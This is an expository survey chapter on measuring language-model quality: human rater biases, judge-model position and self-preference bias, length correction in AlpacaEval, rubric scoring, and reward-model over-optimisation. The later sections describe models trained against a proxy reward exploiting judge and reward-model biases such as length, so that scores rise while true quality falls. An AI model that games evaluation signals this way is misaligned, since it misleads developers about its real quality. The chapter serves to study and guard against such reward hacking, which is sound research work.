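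### Answers with and without their sources

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) ran one such test for question answering in *WebGPT*. They gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser for searching, opening pages and quoting passages, and had it write answers that cited those passages. They first trained it on about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the same browser, then trained a reward model on about 16,000 human comparisons of answers. Their best system generated 64 answers to each question and chose the one the reward model scored highest, a method called best-of-n sampling.

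The team compared this system's answers with people's answers to questions from the Reddit forum behind ELI5, counting each tie as half a win. The system won 56% of the time against answers that the demonstrators had written using the same browser, with raters following the same procedure as in the training comparisons. It won 69% of the time against the highest-voted Reddit answers. For this second comparison, the team removed the citations from the system's answers and hired new raters, who saw only brief instructions. Counting ties the same way, the system that Krishna and colleagues had built for ELI5 won 23% of the time, though it used far less computing power.

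The second result answers the objection about reusing raters, but Nakano and colleagues trust the first more. Without citations, a rater would struggle to check the facts in an answer on an unfamiliar subject. Reddit answers also differ in style from the system's, so raters could often tell the two apart. Many questions on the forum receive only a few careless replies. People who ask there also want original, simple explanations, which the raters were not judging. Some Reddit answers relied on links that the raters were told not to follow.

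These are good reasons to discount the 69%. The 56% came from a fairer comparison, but raters judged it by the criteria used in training, and it set the best of 64 attempts against a single human answer. The system won both comparisons, but neither combined new raters with human answers written under the same conditions as the system's. The feedback did help, since raters preferred the 64-attempt system 68% of the time over the same model trained only on demonstrations.

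The system won these comparisons but still did worse than people on TruthfulQA, a set of short questions that some people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. Its answers were true 75% of the time and both true and informative 54% of the time, which was better than GPT-3.

### One overall choice or separate ratings

When raters make an overall choice, they decide for themselves which qualities matter most. Stiennon and colleagues give a difficult example, in which a woman is struggling to organise her bridal party and is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress with her future mother-in-law, because her own mother left when she was 14. One summary covers both worries but adds that she is unsure whether to try on dresses, which she never says. The other mentions only her fear that she will cry and offend her mother-in-law, and is entirely accurate. Four labellers chose the first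 and three the second. A win rate would record a slight preference for the first summary, but would not show that it was more complete and less accurate.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, measured how people make such trade-offs. They collected 900 texts, some by language models and some human-written references, for three tasks: summarising news, describing products and explaining how to do something. One group of crowdworkers scored each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A second group checked each text for ten kinds of error. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall score.

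Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while factual errors and misstatements of the source lowered it much less. One likely reason is that a refusal is easy to see, whereas finding a false statement may take research. The crowdworkers agreed with each other more about refusals (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about factual errors (0.64).

Separate ratings don't fully solve this problem, because Hosking and colleagues found that people often can't judge each quality on its own. As a check on attention, they sometimes showed crowdworkers a response that the model had written for a different request. Such a response is irrelevant, but it is no more likely to be false or to contradict itself. Crowdworkers correctly marked it as irrelevant, but also marked it as less factual and more self-contradictory. They seem to have formed a general impression that affected all their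 ratings. Better instructions and training might reduce this effect, so it may have been weaker among Stiennon and colleagues' labellers, who had both.

### Confident wording

Raters may also take a confident tone as a sign of accuracy. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues added hidden instructions that made models answer either authoritatively or cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic. Because tone might change the real number of errors, they checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves and compared their counts with the crowdworkers'.

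Crowdworkers missed many factual errors and misstatements of the source, and missed more of them when the response sounded confident. This bias was strong enough that they found more factual errors in cautious responses than in responses with no added instruction, while the researchers found fewer. The cautious responses tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers' counts are an imperfect standard because they were testing their own hypothesis, but this seems unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

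Overall scores also rose with perceived confidence (correlation 0.68). Good answers may sound more confident, so the correlation alone does not prove a bias. Still, training on such scores could teach a model to sound sure of itself. Hosking and colleagues found some sign of this in Llama 2, a Meta model trained with RLHF. It sounded more confident than the other models when their outputs were rated equally good. They call this evidence preliminary because the models also differed in other ways.

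### How much of the improvement is length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, asked how much of the benefit of RLHF comes from longer outputs. They trained models with seven billion parameters on three datasets: the WebGPT comparisons, technical questions from Stack Exchange, and artificial dialogues called RLCD. RLHF made the outputs longer on all three. The average length on the WebGPT questions rose from 100 to 230 tokens.

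They first sorted outputs into groups of similar length, each covering a range of 20 tokens, and measured how much RLHF raised the reward within each group. The share of the improvement that did not come from length is then

$$\frac{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left(\bar r^{\,\text{RLHF}}_b - \bar r^{\,\text{SFT}}_b\right)}{\bar r^{\,\text{RLHF}} - \bar r^{\,\text{SFT}}}$$

where $\bar r$ is an average reward-model score, $b$ is a length group, $n_b$ is the number of outputs from both models in that group, and $N$ is the total number of outputs. If RLHF only made outputs longer, scores within each group would not change and the share would be zero.

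The researchers then repeated the training with the reward model removed. The new reward depended only on length:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

It is highest when output $y$ has the target length $L$, which was 156 tokens for the WebGPT questions. The table shows how often each trained model beat the SFT model.

| Dataset | Reward gain not due to length | Win rate of ordinary RLHF | Win rate with length-only reward |
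|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT questions | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack Exchange | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD dialogues | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The length-only reward did about as well as a reward model trained on thousands of preferences, but length alone does not explain this result. On the WebGPT questions, the length-only model's answers averaged only 118 tokens, barely more than the SFT model's. When Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers from the SFT model and kept the longest, the average rose to 141 tokens, but the win rate was only 48%. Training for length must therefore have changed the writing in other ways. The researchers suggest that the KL penalty discouraged the model from padding its answers with repetition, so it became more descriptive instead.

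A model can gain several points in win rate over its SFT version without receiving any information about what people prefer, so a gain of that size is weak evidence that it has learned their preferences.

The win rates in this study came from language models prompted to imitate human raters, and such judges may favour length more than people do. Length had a smaller effect with Stiennon and colleagues' human labellers, explaining about a third of the gap between two models. The narrow range of lengths in their dataset also limited the effect.

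### What people ask for and what they reward

A preference for longer answers is a flaw in the measurement only if people don't actually want longer answers. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares what people said they wanted with what they rewarded, using PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. In PRISM, 1,396 people first rated the importance of qualities such as factuality, safety and creativity. They then chatted with language models and rated up to four models' responses to the same opening message on a scale from 1 to 100.

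On average, participants rated helpfulness and factuality as most important, at about 90 out of 100. But of the measured response features, length had the strongest association with the ratings. A response one standard deviation longer than those it was compared with scored 5.6 points higher, with the other features and the model held constant. Relevance to the request was associated with an increase of 3.7 points, lists and headings with an increase of 1.9, and refusals and disclaimers with a decrease of 2.1.

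Participants who said that a quality mattered more to them did not, on average, give more weight to the text feature meant to represent it. People may not know what drives their own ratings, or the text features may have been poor measures. For example, the researchers used the density of numbers and names to represent factuality, but this had almost no relation to how factual people found a response. When the researchers instead used other participants' impressions of each model, people who said factuality mattered more to them tended to give higher ratings to models that others found factual.

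People therefore do give higher ratings to responses that seem to have the qualities they say they want, but these impressions may be misleading. Participants also found longer responses more factual, so someone who sincerely wants accurate answers may reward long ones because they seem more accurate.

Other people have a real preference about length. Participants who asked for shorter responses in some conversations gave length less weight in other conversations, and those who asked for longer ones gave it more. A single correction for length, like the one Stiennon and colleagues used, would be too strong for some of these people and too weak for others.

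The study concerns general chat, and its results are associations rather than the effects of changing one feature at a time. The link with length was weaker later in the conversations, when participants compared two responses from the same model. At that stage, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with an increase of 1.8 points.

### Do people still prefer model summaries?

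By 2023, some researchers thought that language models had largely solved summarisation, partly because people often preferred the models' summaries to the reference summaries. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) tested this view with five leading models of early 2026: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5. It used five datasets, all harder to summarise than Reddit posts or single news stories. CNNSum contains long Chinese web novels, SciNews pairs research papers with articles for general readers, and DiverseSumm combines several news reports on one event. VISTA contains recorded scientific talks, and EurLexSum contains European Union laws in 24 languages.

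For each of 1,820 inputs, three crowdworkers saw the source with six unlabelled summaries, one by a person and five by the models. They rated each summary from 1 to 5 on informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, and ranked all six by overall quality. Candidates first had to show that their ratings matched those of subject experts, and 167 of 787 passed. None of the crowdworkers had supplied training data for the models as part of the study, so the objection about reusing raters is much weaker here.

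People ranked the human summary above the model's in 66% to 90% of pairings. The human summaries also scored higher on informativeness and faithfulness, by 0.17 to 0.51 points on a five-point scale, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher on coherence. These differences are modest, so the high win rates show how consistently people preferred the human summaries more than how strongly. Length cannot explain the result, because the human summaries were shorter relative to their sources. They also used a more varied vocabulary and followed the order of the source less closely.

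This reverses earlier findings by Ziegler and colleagues, Stiennon and colleagues, and Hosking and colleagues that people preferred model outputs to references. Liu and colleagues also cite Pu, Gao and Wan, who in 2023 concluded from such preferences that conventional summarisation research was no longer necessary.

Liu and colleagues attribute much of the difference to protocol, arguing that a single overall judgement mixes fluency with content and so favours models. But their own win rates come from overall rankings, and the human summaries won those too. Rating the four qualities separately may have made people pay more attention to content when they ranked the summaries. Testing that would have required a second group who gave only an overall ranking.

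Differences in reference quality explain more. The weak CNN/DailyMail references and Reddit users' own summaries were probably easier to beat than the references in Liu and colleagues' study, which include official summaries of laws and synopses by professional editors. Liu and colleagues also report that when Zhang and colleagues (2024) commissioned news summaries from freelance writers, models and people did about equally well.

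Liu and colleagues ran a similar check, mainly because the models might have seen the original references during training. They hired 81 people to write 120 new summaries without AI tools and allowed up to two hours for each. The table shows how many points higher the human summaries scored than the average of the five models, on the five-point scale.

| Dataset | Informativeness, original references | Informativeness, new summaries | Faithfulness, original references | Faithfulness, new summaries |
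|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSum | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| SciNews | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| DiverseSumm | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| VISTA | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| EurLexSum | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.44 |

People's lead over the models grew in every case with the new summaries, so unusually good original references can't be the reason people won. However, each dataset had only 24 new summaries, and their writers, unlike the original writers, followed the same detailed instructions as the models.

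Harder source material probably helps explain why models matched freelance writers in 2024 but stronger models later lost to human writers. Better references alone would not explain it. When Liu and colleagues divided the SciNews papers into three groups by length and had language models score the summaries, the human lead in informativeness was 0.18 points for the shortest papers and 0.54 for the longest. Earlier tests mostly used texts of a page or two, where there is less to select and combine. Weak references and short sources together seem to explain most of the conflict between the results, and the rating protocol explains a smaller part.

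The faithfulness ratings may be unreliable. The novels in CNNSum can run to more than 100,000 characters, so crowdworkers probably did not check every claim in six summaries against the text. On SciNews, crowdworkers rated the human summaries as more faithful than the models', but when software checked each claim against the research paper alone, the human summaries scored 0.69 and the models' between 0.72 and 0.75. Liu and colleagues explain that science writers add accurate background that is not in the paper. When the software could also search the web, the human summaries scored higher than the models' on average. But if faithfulness means saying only what the source supports, the models did better on this dataset, and the crowdworkers' ratings did not show it.

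The wording of the request also made some difference. In a smaller test, people found the human summary more informative 71% of the time. This fell to 66% when the researchers told the models to list the main claims before writing, and rose to 75% when they gave only a one-sentence request. Liu and colleagues collected the summaries between March and May 2026, and developers have released more capable models since, so the size of the human lead may have changed.

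## Judge models and reward models in place of people

In the 2026 summarisation study by Liu and colleagues, three people read every source along with six summaries of it. Few researchers can repeat that after each change to a training method, so most use a program to choose between outputs. Some use a judge model, a general-purpose language model prompted to compare texts. Others use a reward model, trained on past human choices to score each output.

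On ordinary outputs, judge models and reward models can agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. But both make consistent errors, which a model trained to score well can learn to exploit.

### From a prompt to a win rate

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DPO, used a typical procedure. GPT-4 received a Reddit post and two summaries labelled A and B, one from the model under test and one from the dataset. The prompt asked which summary better covered the most important points. GPT-4 had to compare the two in one sentence, then write only the letter of its choice on a new line, where a program could read it and count the tested model's wins.

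Judges often favour whichever text comes first, or whichever comes last. Rafailov and colleagues put the summaries in random order each time, which balances this bias over a large test set but leaves each individual choice unreliable. A more thorough method is to ask the judge twice, swapping the order. If the judge gives probabilities, researchers can average the two:

$$w(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[p_1(x) + p_2(x)\big]$$

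Here $p_1(x)$ is the probability the judge assigns to the tested model's output on input $x$ when that output comes first, and $p_2(x)$ is the probability when it comes second. The win rate is the average of $w(x)$ over all inputs, multiplied by 100. If the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.4, the input contributes 0.65 of a win.

If the judge gives only a letter, researchers can record a win or loss when it makes the same choice in both orders, and a tie when it doesn't. Suppose that in 100 comparisons a judge picks the tested model's output in both orders 45 times, picks the reference in both orders 25 times, and changes its choice 30 times. Counting each tie as half a win gives a win rate of 60%. Leaving the ties out gives 45 out of 70, or 64%. Readers can't tell from either number that the judge had no stable preference in 30 of the comparisons.

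Judge models often change their answer when the order of the options is swapped. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) reports that, with two news summaries, GPT-4 did so 25% of the time on average, GPT-3.5 58% of the time, and the smallest version of Llama 2 89% of the time.

### How often judges agree with people

To check GPT-4's choices, Rafailov and colleagues also asked volunteers to judge summaries of Reddit posts. Each comparison was between one model's summaries and those of an RLHF model at its best sampling setting. The researchers tried two prompts for GPT-4. The "simple" prompt asked only about the important points, and the "concise" prompt added that a good summary leaves out unimportant details.

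| | DPO model | SFT model | RLHF model with more random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, people | 58% | 43% | 17% |
| Win rate, GPT-4 with simple prompt | 47% | 27% | 13% |
| Win rate, GPT-4 with concise prompt | 54% | 32% | 12% |
| Agreement, GPT-4 (simple) and a person | 70% | 77% | 86% |
| Agreement, GPT-4 (concise) and a person | 67% | 79% | 85% |
| Agreement, two people | 65% | not measured | 87% |

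GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as they agreed with each other, and ranked the three models in the same order, but it gave them lower win rates than people did in every comparison. The DPO model lost to the RLHF model under the simple prompt but won under the concise one, as it did with human judges. The concise prompt slightly lowered agreement on individual pairs, but Rafailov and colleagues used it for their main results because its win rates were generally closer to people's. That was sensible, but they chose the prompt and assessed the judge on the same data, so the match may be somewhat worse on new data.

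Agreement also depends on how different the outputs are. It was highest for the random-sampling model, whose summaries were clearly worse, and lowest for the DPO model, where people also found the choice hardest. A judge validated on easy pairs may therefore do much worse when comparing two versions of a well-trained model.

As with the labellers in the study by Stiennon and colleagues, a high rate of agreement can hide a bias. Let $a$ be the share of pairs on which a person prefers the tested model's output and the judge prefers the reference, and let $b$ be the share on which the reverse happens. Then:

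$$\text{disagreement} = a + b, \qquad \text{people's win rate} - \text{judge's win rate} = a - b$$

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) checked GPT-4's judgements of summaries against people's. In one part of this validation, nearly all the disagreements seem to have gone the same way. They first had GPT-4 judge pairs of summaries that Stiennon and colleagues' labellers had already compared. GPT-4 matched the labellers 71.7% of the time on Reddit posts and 65.5% on news, about as often as the labellers matched each other. They then tested GPT-4 on outputs from their own models. For each model and type of text, two people compared the model's summaries with the reference summaries for 25 inputs.

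| | RLHF, Reddit | SFT, Reddit | RLHF, news | SFT, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, GPT-4 | 40% | 40% | 24% | 8% |
| Win rate, people | 48% | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Agreement, GPT-4 and people | 69% | 72% | 74% | 72% |

Kirk and colleagues describe the agreement as good, and the four rates are similar, but GPT-4's errors in judging the SFT model were very different on the two datasets. On Reddit posts, the disagreements in each direction cancelled out. On news, GPT-4's win rate for the model was 22 points lower than people's and the disagreement rate was 28%, so by the formulas above $a$ was about 25% and $b$ about 3%. As a result, GPT-4 rated the RLHF model much better than the SFT model on news, while people rated them equal. The true gap may be smaller, because GPT-4's 8% win rate represents only two wins in 25 inputs. A later section discusses what this means for claims about generalisation.

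### Machine text and human text

Win rates against a reference usually compare a model's text with a person's, and judges may favour machine-written text. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind to the Human Touch*, tested this with nine fairly small judges, most with 1 to 12 billion parameters. They used news articles from CNN/DailyMail and how-to articles from WikiSum. To limit the effect of length, they kept only articles whose human summaries had 95 to 105 words, and asked the models for summaries of about 100 words. Each judge compared each pair in both orders.

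The researchers measured how much each machine summary overlapped with the human one by averaging four word-overlap scores, two versions of ROUGE and two of BLEU. To get pairs with high overlap, they also had models rephrase the human summaries while keeping as many long phrases as possible.

The judge models rarely chose the human summary in both orders of presentation. All but the smallest chose the machine summary more often when it overlapped less with the human one, even when a one-billion-parameter model had written it. As overlap increased, the judges more often changed their answers when the order was swapped. Larger judges tended to choose the second summary, and smaller ones the first.

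More reversals are expected at high overlap, because nearly identical summaries give a judge little to choose between. The preference for machine text is harder to interpret. Fang and colleagues did not ask people to rate the summaries. Many CNN/DailyMail references are poor, as an earlier section explained, so the judges may have had good reason to reject some of them. But poor references are less likely to explain why the judges so rarely chose the human summary over one from a very small model.

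Judges may also favour their own writing. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise 1,000 articles from each of two news datasets, then judge pairs of summaries without being told who wrote them. If two models agreed about quality, their average preferences for their own summaries would add up to 1. For example, if GPT-4 gave its own summaries an average probability of 0.7 against Llama 2's, Llama 2 would give its own 0.3. The actual sums were greater than 1, which a difference in quality can't explain because both models judged the same pairs. The sums don't show which model was biased. All three models favoured their own summaries most strongly when the alternative was a human summary.

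The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. The better a model became at this, the more it preferred them. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the length of summaries or counting their vowels, followed the same trend. In another test, the researchers told the judge who had written each summary, sometimes falsely. On one dataset, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary was labelled as their own, but the labels had no clear effect on the other dataset. Recognition may cause some of the preference, although Panickssery and colleagues say the correlation doesn't prove it.

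Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, object that a model may choose its own text because that text is better. They had 12 models write image captions and score all the captions, including their own. After adjusting for how high each judge tended to score, they compared each model's score for its own captions with the other judges' scores for the same captions. This largely removes the effect of quality, since all the judges rated the same texts.

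All 12 models still gave their own captions higher scores than the average judge did. Some also favoured captions from related models, perhaps because they shared components or training data, so using a different model as the judge may not remove the bias. A weighted combination of several judges reduced it. The captions were about a sentence long, and the bias may be stronger or weaker for summaries.

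### Correcting for length

A judge's preference for longer responses can greatly change scores on AlpacaEval, a widely used test of how well models follow instructions. A model responds to 805 instructions, and a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares each response with one from a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. The win rate is the average probability the judge gives that the model's response is the better one. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that telling the baseline model itself to give as much detail as possible raised its win rate from 50% to 64.3%, and telling it to be concise lowered its win rate to 22.9%.

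Their correction estimates what the win rate would have been if both models' responses had been equally long. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's choices:

$$P(m \text{ beats } b \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi \tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

Here $m$ is the tested model, $b$ is the baseline, and $\sigma$ is the function that turns a number into a probability, as in the reward model's loss. The difference in overall quality between the two models is $\theta_m - \theta_b$. In the length term, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the responses, $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference between them, and $\phi$ is how strongly that difference affects the judge's preference. Because tanh levels off at 1, each increase in length matters less than the one before. The last term accounts for the difficulty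 of instruction $x$, written $\gamma_x$.

The researchers compute the corrected win rate by setting the length term to zero and averaging the resulting probabilities over all the instructions. Suppose that $\theta_m - \theta_b$ is −0.4, $\phi$ is 1, and the instruction term is zero. If the tested model's response is one standard deviation longer, the length term is $\tanh(1) = 0.76$, and the predicted chance of winning is $\sigma(0.36)$, or 59%. At two standard deviations, it is 64%. With the length term removed, it is $\sigma(-0.4)$, or 40%. Under the regression, the tested model wins most of its comparisons because its responses are longer.

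The table shows how much the correction reduced the effect of asking for shorter or longer responses.

| Model | Uncorrected: concise / normal / detailed | Corrected: concise / normal / detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9 / 50.0 / 64.3 | 41.9 / 50.0 / 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 / 18.3 / 24.6 | 23.0 / 23.7 / 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 / 15.7 / 24.4 | 18.2 / 25.3 / 30.3 |

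The correction also brought AlpacaEval's ranking of models closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare responses to their own questions. The rank correlation across 38 models rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the increase could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Open models trained with RLHF fell furthest in the rankings, which suggests their developers had trained them, deliberately or not, to exploit the judge's preference for length.

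This length correction can remove a real improvement, as can the one Stiennon and colleagues applied to human choices. It also adjusts only for length, and outputs with no useful content have earned high automatic win rates.

### Checklists and conditional scores

Instead of asking for one overall choice, some newer tests ask the judge narrower questions. One approach is a rubric, a list of things that a good response should and shouldn't do. In HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, doctors wrote separate criteria for each of a large set of conversations about health. Each criterion is worth a number of points, which is negative if it describes a fault. A judge model decides which criteria the response meets, and the score for that response is:

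$$S = \frac{\text{total points for the criteria met}}{\text{total positive points available}}$$

Suppose a rubric gives 8 points for advising emergency care, 5 for asking about medication, and −6 for suggesting an unsafe dose. A response that advises emergency care but also suggests the unsafe dose scores 2 out of a possible 13 points, or 15%. A judge making an overall choice might overlook the dose in an otherwise fluent response, but a judge using the rubric has to check for it. Experts also decide in advance how much each fault matters. However, the judge can still be wrong about an individual criterion, and a longer response has more chances to meet the positive ones.

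A score for faithfulness alone rewards empty answers, because a model can avoid unsupported claims by saying almost nothing. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by first checking whether the response does what the user asked. Its test has 1,719 requests, including summarisation, question answering and rewriting, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens. If a user asks for the main advantages and disadvantages of wind energy, a reply that it is clean but "has some challenges too" is faithful to the document but fails this first check. A response counts as accurate only if it passes the check and the document supports every claim that needs support.

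If 90 out of 100 responses are faithful but 12 of those don't properly answer the request, the final score is 78%. Checking that responses answer the request stops a model from gaining points by being vague, and checking that they are faithful stops it from gaining points for impressive but invented details.

Three models (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) judge each response, and the test averages their scores to reduce the effect of any one judge's bias. Jacovi and colleagues tried seven prompts for the faithfulness check on about 400 human-labelled responses and chose the best one for each judge.

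| Judge | Correct decisions | Faithful responses rejected | Unfaithful responses accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.5% | 11.3% | 45.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 87.0% | 5.2% | 56.5% |
| GPT-4o | 80.5% | 17.2% | 32.3% |

The share of correct decisions looks high, but about 87% of the responses were faithful, so a program that accepted everything would have done about as well. The judges missed between a third and just over half of the unfaithful ones. These errors also make models look more alike than they are. If $g$ is the true share of faithful responses, $r$ is the share of faithful responses that a judge rejects, and $u$ is the share of unfaithful ones that it accepts, then the measured score before the check on usefulness is:

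$$g(1 - r) + (1 - g)u$$

The measured difference between two models is therefore the true difference multiplied by $1 - r - u$. Averaged over the three judges, this factor is about 0.44, so a true gap of 10 points would be measured as about 4.4. This assumes that each judge's error rates are the same for every model's responses, which may not be true if judges show self-preference.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes the current version, which keeps the two checks but uses two different judges and tests a slightly changed prompt. Scores from the two versions are not directly comparable, because a model's score could change even if its responses stayed the same.

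### What a reward model has learned

Reward models have many of the same uses as judge models, and some studies rely on them almost entirely. In *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2026) had five models respond to each prompt and used a reward model to rank the responses. They trained models on these rankings, then tested how well those models reproduced the reward model's order and the quality of their responses. The ranking test measures agreement with people only to the extent that the reward model agrees with them.

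Stiennon and colleagues tested what their reward models had learned. They had labellers improve summaries with small edits, then checked whether the reward model scored the edited versions higher. They also tested the models on reference summaries in which they had swapped people's roles, so that each summary attributed an action to the wrong person, and on news summaries, which were not part of the models' training.

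| Test | Smaller reward model | Larger reward model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the improved summary | 79.4% | 82.8% | 84.1% |
| Prefers the improved summary when the edit made it shorter | – | 62.6% | 76.4% |
| Prefers the original to the version with roles swapped | 92.9% | 97.2% | – |
| Agrees with a labeller on news summaries | 62.4% | 66.5% | 66.9% |

The larger reward model almost always detected swapped roles, an error that would barely change a ROUGE score. It also agreed with labellers on news summaries about as often as labellers agreed with each other. Its main weakness was in recognising improvements that made a summary shorter. It did almost 14 points worse than people on these, though it was nearly as good as people at recognising improvements in general.

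A reward model's bias toward length can carry over into the language models trained with it. *RM-Bench* (2024) measured how often reward models preferred a good, concise response to a worse but longer one. Language models trained with the reward models that did this more often benefited more when AlpacaEval win rates were corrected for length, which suggests that they relied less on length to win.

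### Training too hard against the score

A reward model that passes these tests can still fail once a language model trains against it. Stiennon and colleagues used an earlier version of their reward model to train a series of summarisers, varying the KL penalty so that some stayed close to the SFT model and others moved far from it. Labellers then compared the results with the reference summaries. Light training improved the summaries, but with further training people liked them less, even as the reward model predicted that they would like them more. Eventually the predictions became anti-correlated with people's preferences, so a higher score tended to go with a worse summary.

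Measuring this in detail would take a great many human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a six-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used the labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between three million and three billion parameters. They then optimised language models against a proxy and recorded the scores from both the proxy and the gold model. The proxy represents the reward model that developers use in practice, and the gold model represents what people really prefer.

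To measure how far optimisation had moved a language model, they used the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model $\pi$ and the initial one $\pi_{\text{init}}$:

$$d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}$$

Gao and colleagues found that the gold score followed one curve for best-of-n sampling and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

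The initial model's score is set at zero. In both formulas, $\alpha$ describes how fast the gold score rises at first and $\beta$ how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. Both values differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy.

For best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to zero at $d = \alpha/\beta$. For example, if $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.2, the peak would be at $d = 2.5$. This is a KL divergence of 6.25, or choosing the best of about 1,400 responses. At $d = 5$, the chosen responses would be no better than the initial model's, although the proxy would rate them much higher. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the gold score is $\beta d$.

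The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it at n = 60,000, where its prediction held. This makes the formula more convincing than a curve fitted after the fact. Larger proxies and more training data allowed more optimisation before the gold score fell. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies learned almost nothing useful. A larger language model started with better responses and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same distance.

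A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence from the starting model. It acted much like stopping training early, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. Reinforcement learning also used a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to get the same improvement, so a divergence that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other.

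### Why the true score falls

Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall on its own. Suppose the proxy score is the true score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, and both follow a normal distribution. Choosing responses with a high proxy score selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise. The share of the apparent gain that is real is:

$$\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}$$

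If the two variances are equal, half of the gain in the proxy score is a gain in the true score. The true score keeps rising, but more slowly than the proxy.

Gao and colleagues think the fall happens mainly because optimisation produces responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, longer answers may usually have been better in the training data, so the proxy scores longer answers higher. Once answers become longer than any in that data, extra length makes them worse, but the proxy's score keeps rising. Testing the proxy on more answers like those in its training data would not reveal the problem, because length is a good guide to quality among them.

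Collecting new labels as the model changes should help, because the reward model then learns from the kind of response it has to judge. Gao and colleagues calculate that, if the curve's coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, covering a distance $d$ in $k$ rounds, with a new reward model each time, raises the final gold score by $\beta d \log k$. Four rounds would give about 2.4 times the gold score of a single round at the distance where the single round peaks. They did not test the formula, and they expect it to fail if the rounds are too short.

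Their experiments also leave out human error. The gold model's labels are correct by definition, whereas people make mistakes and can prefer a response that only looks good. A language model could exploit those mistakes too, and the gold score would not show it. The proxies and the gold model also had similar designs, so they may have shared more errors than a reward model shares with people.

DPO is also prone to over-optimisation, even though it uses no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold score for DPO and similar methods, and found that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted the results well. Adding a length correction to the training did not prevent the decline, and may have made it worse, so length is not the only thing these models exploit. Lambert,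 in slides for a course on RLHF, says the same pattern recurs in training runs, with the reward still rising after other evaluations have peaked.

### Testing the measure again

AlpacaEval shows how a reasonable measure can become less reliable through use. Its developers originally wanted a quick way to check progress on one model. They balanced the order of the responses but did not correct for length, because people in their data showed a preference for longer responses similar to the judge model's. Dubois and colleagues explain that the problem emerged when AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard and models began to exploit the judge's biases in ways that probably wouldn't have worked on people.

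Researchers still validate judge models by their correlation with human judgements. *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026), for example, cites AlpacaEval's high correlation to justify using its method to measure "overall alignment performance". That correlation comes from ranking dozens of chat models on AlpacaEval's own instructions. *MixDPO* compares small models with their own SFT versions on prompts from other datasets, where the differences are probably subtler and the judge may be less accurate. It also reports how strongly each model favours the responses that people chose in existing data, which avoids the judge but doesn't test what the models write.

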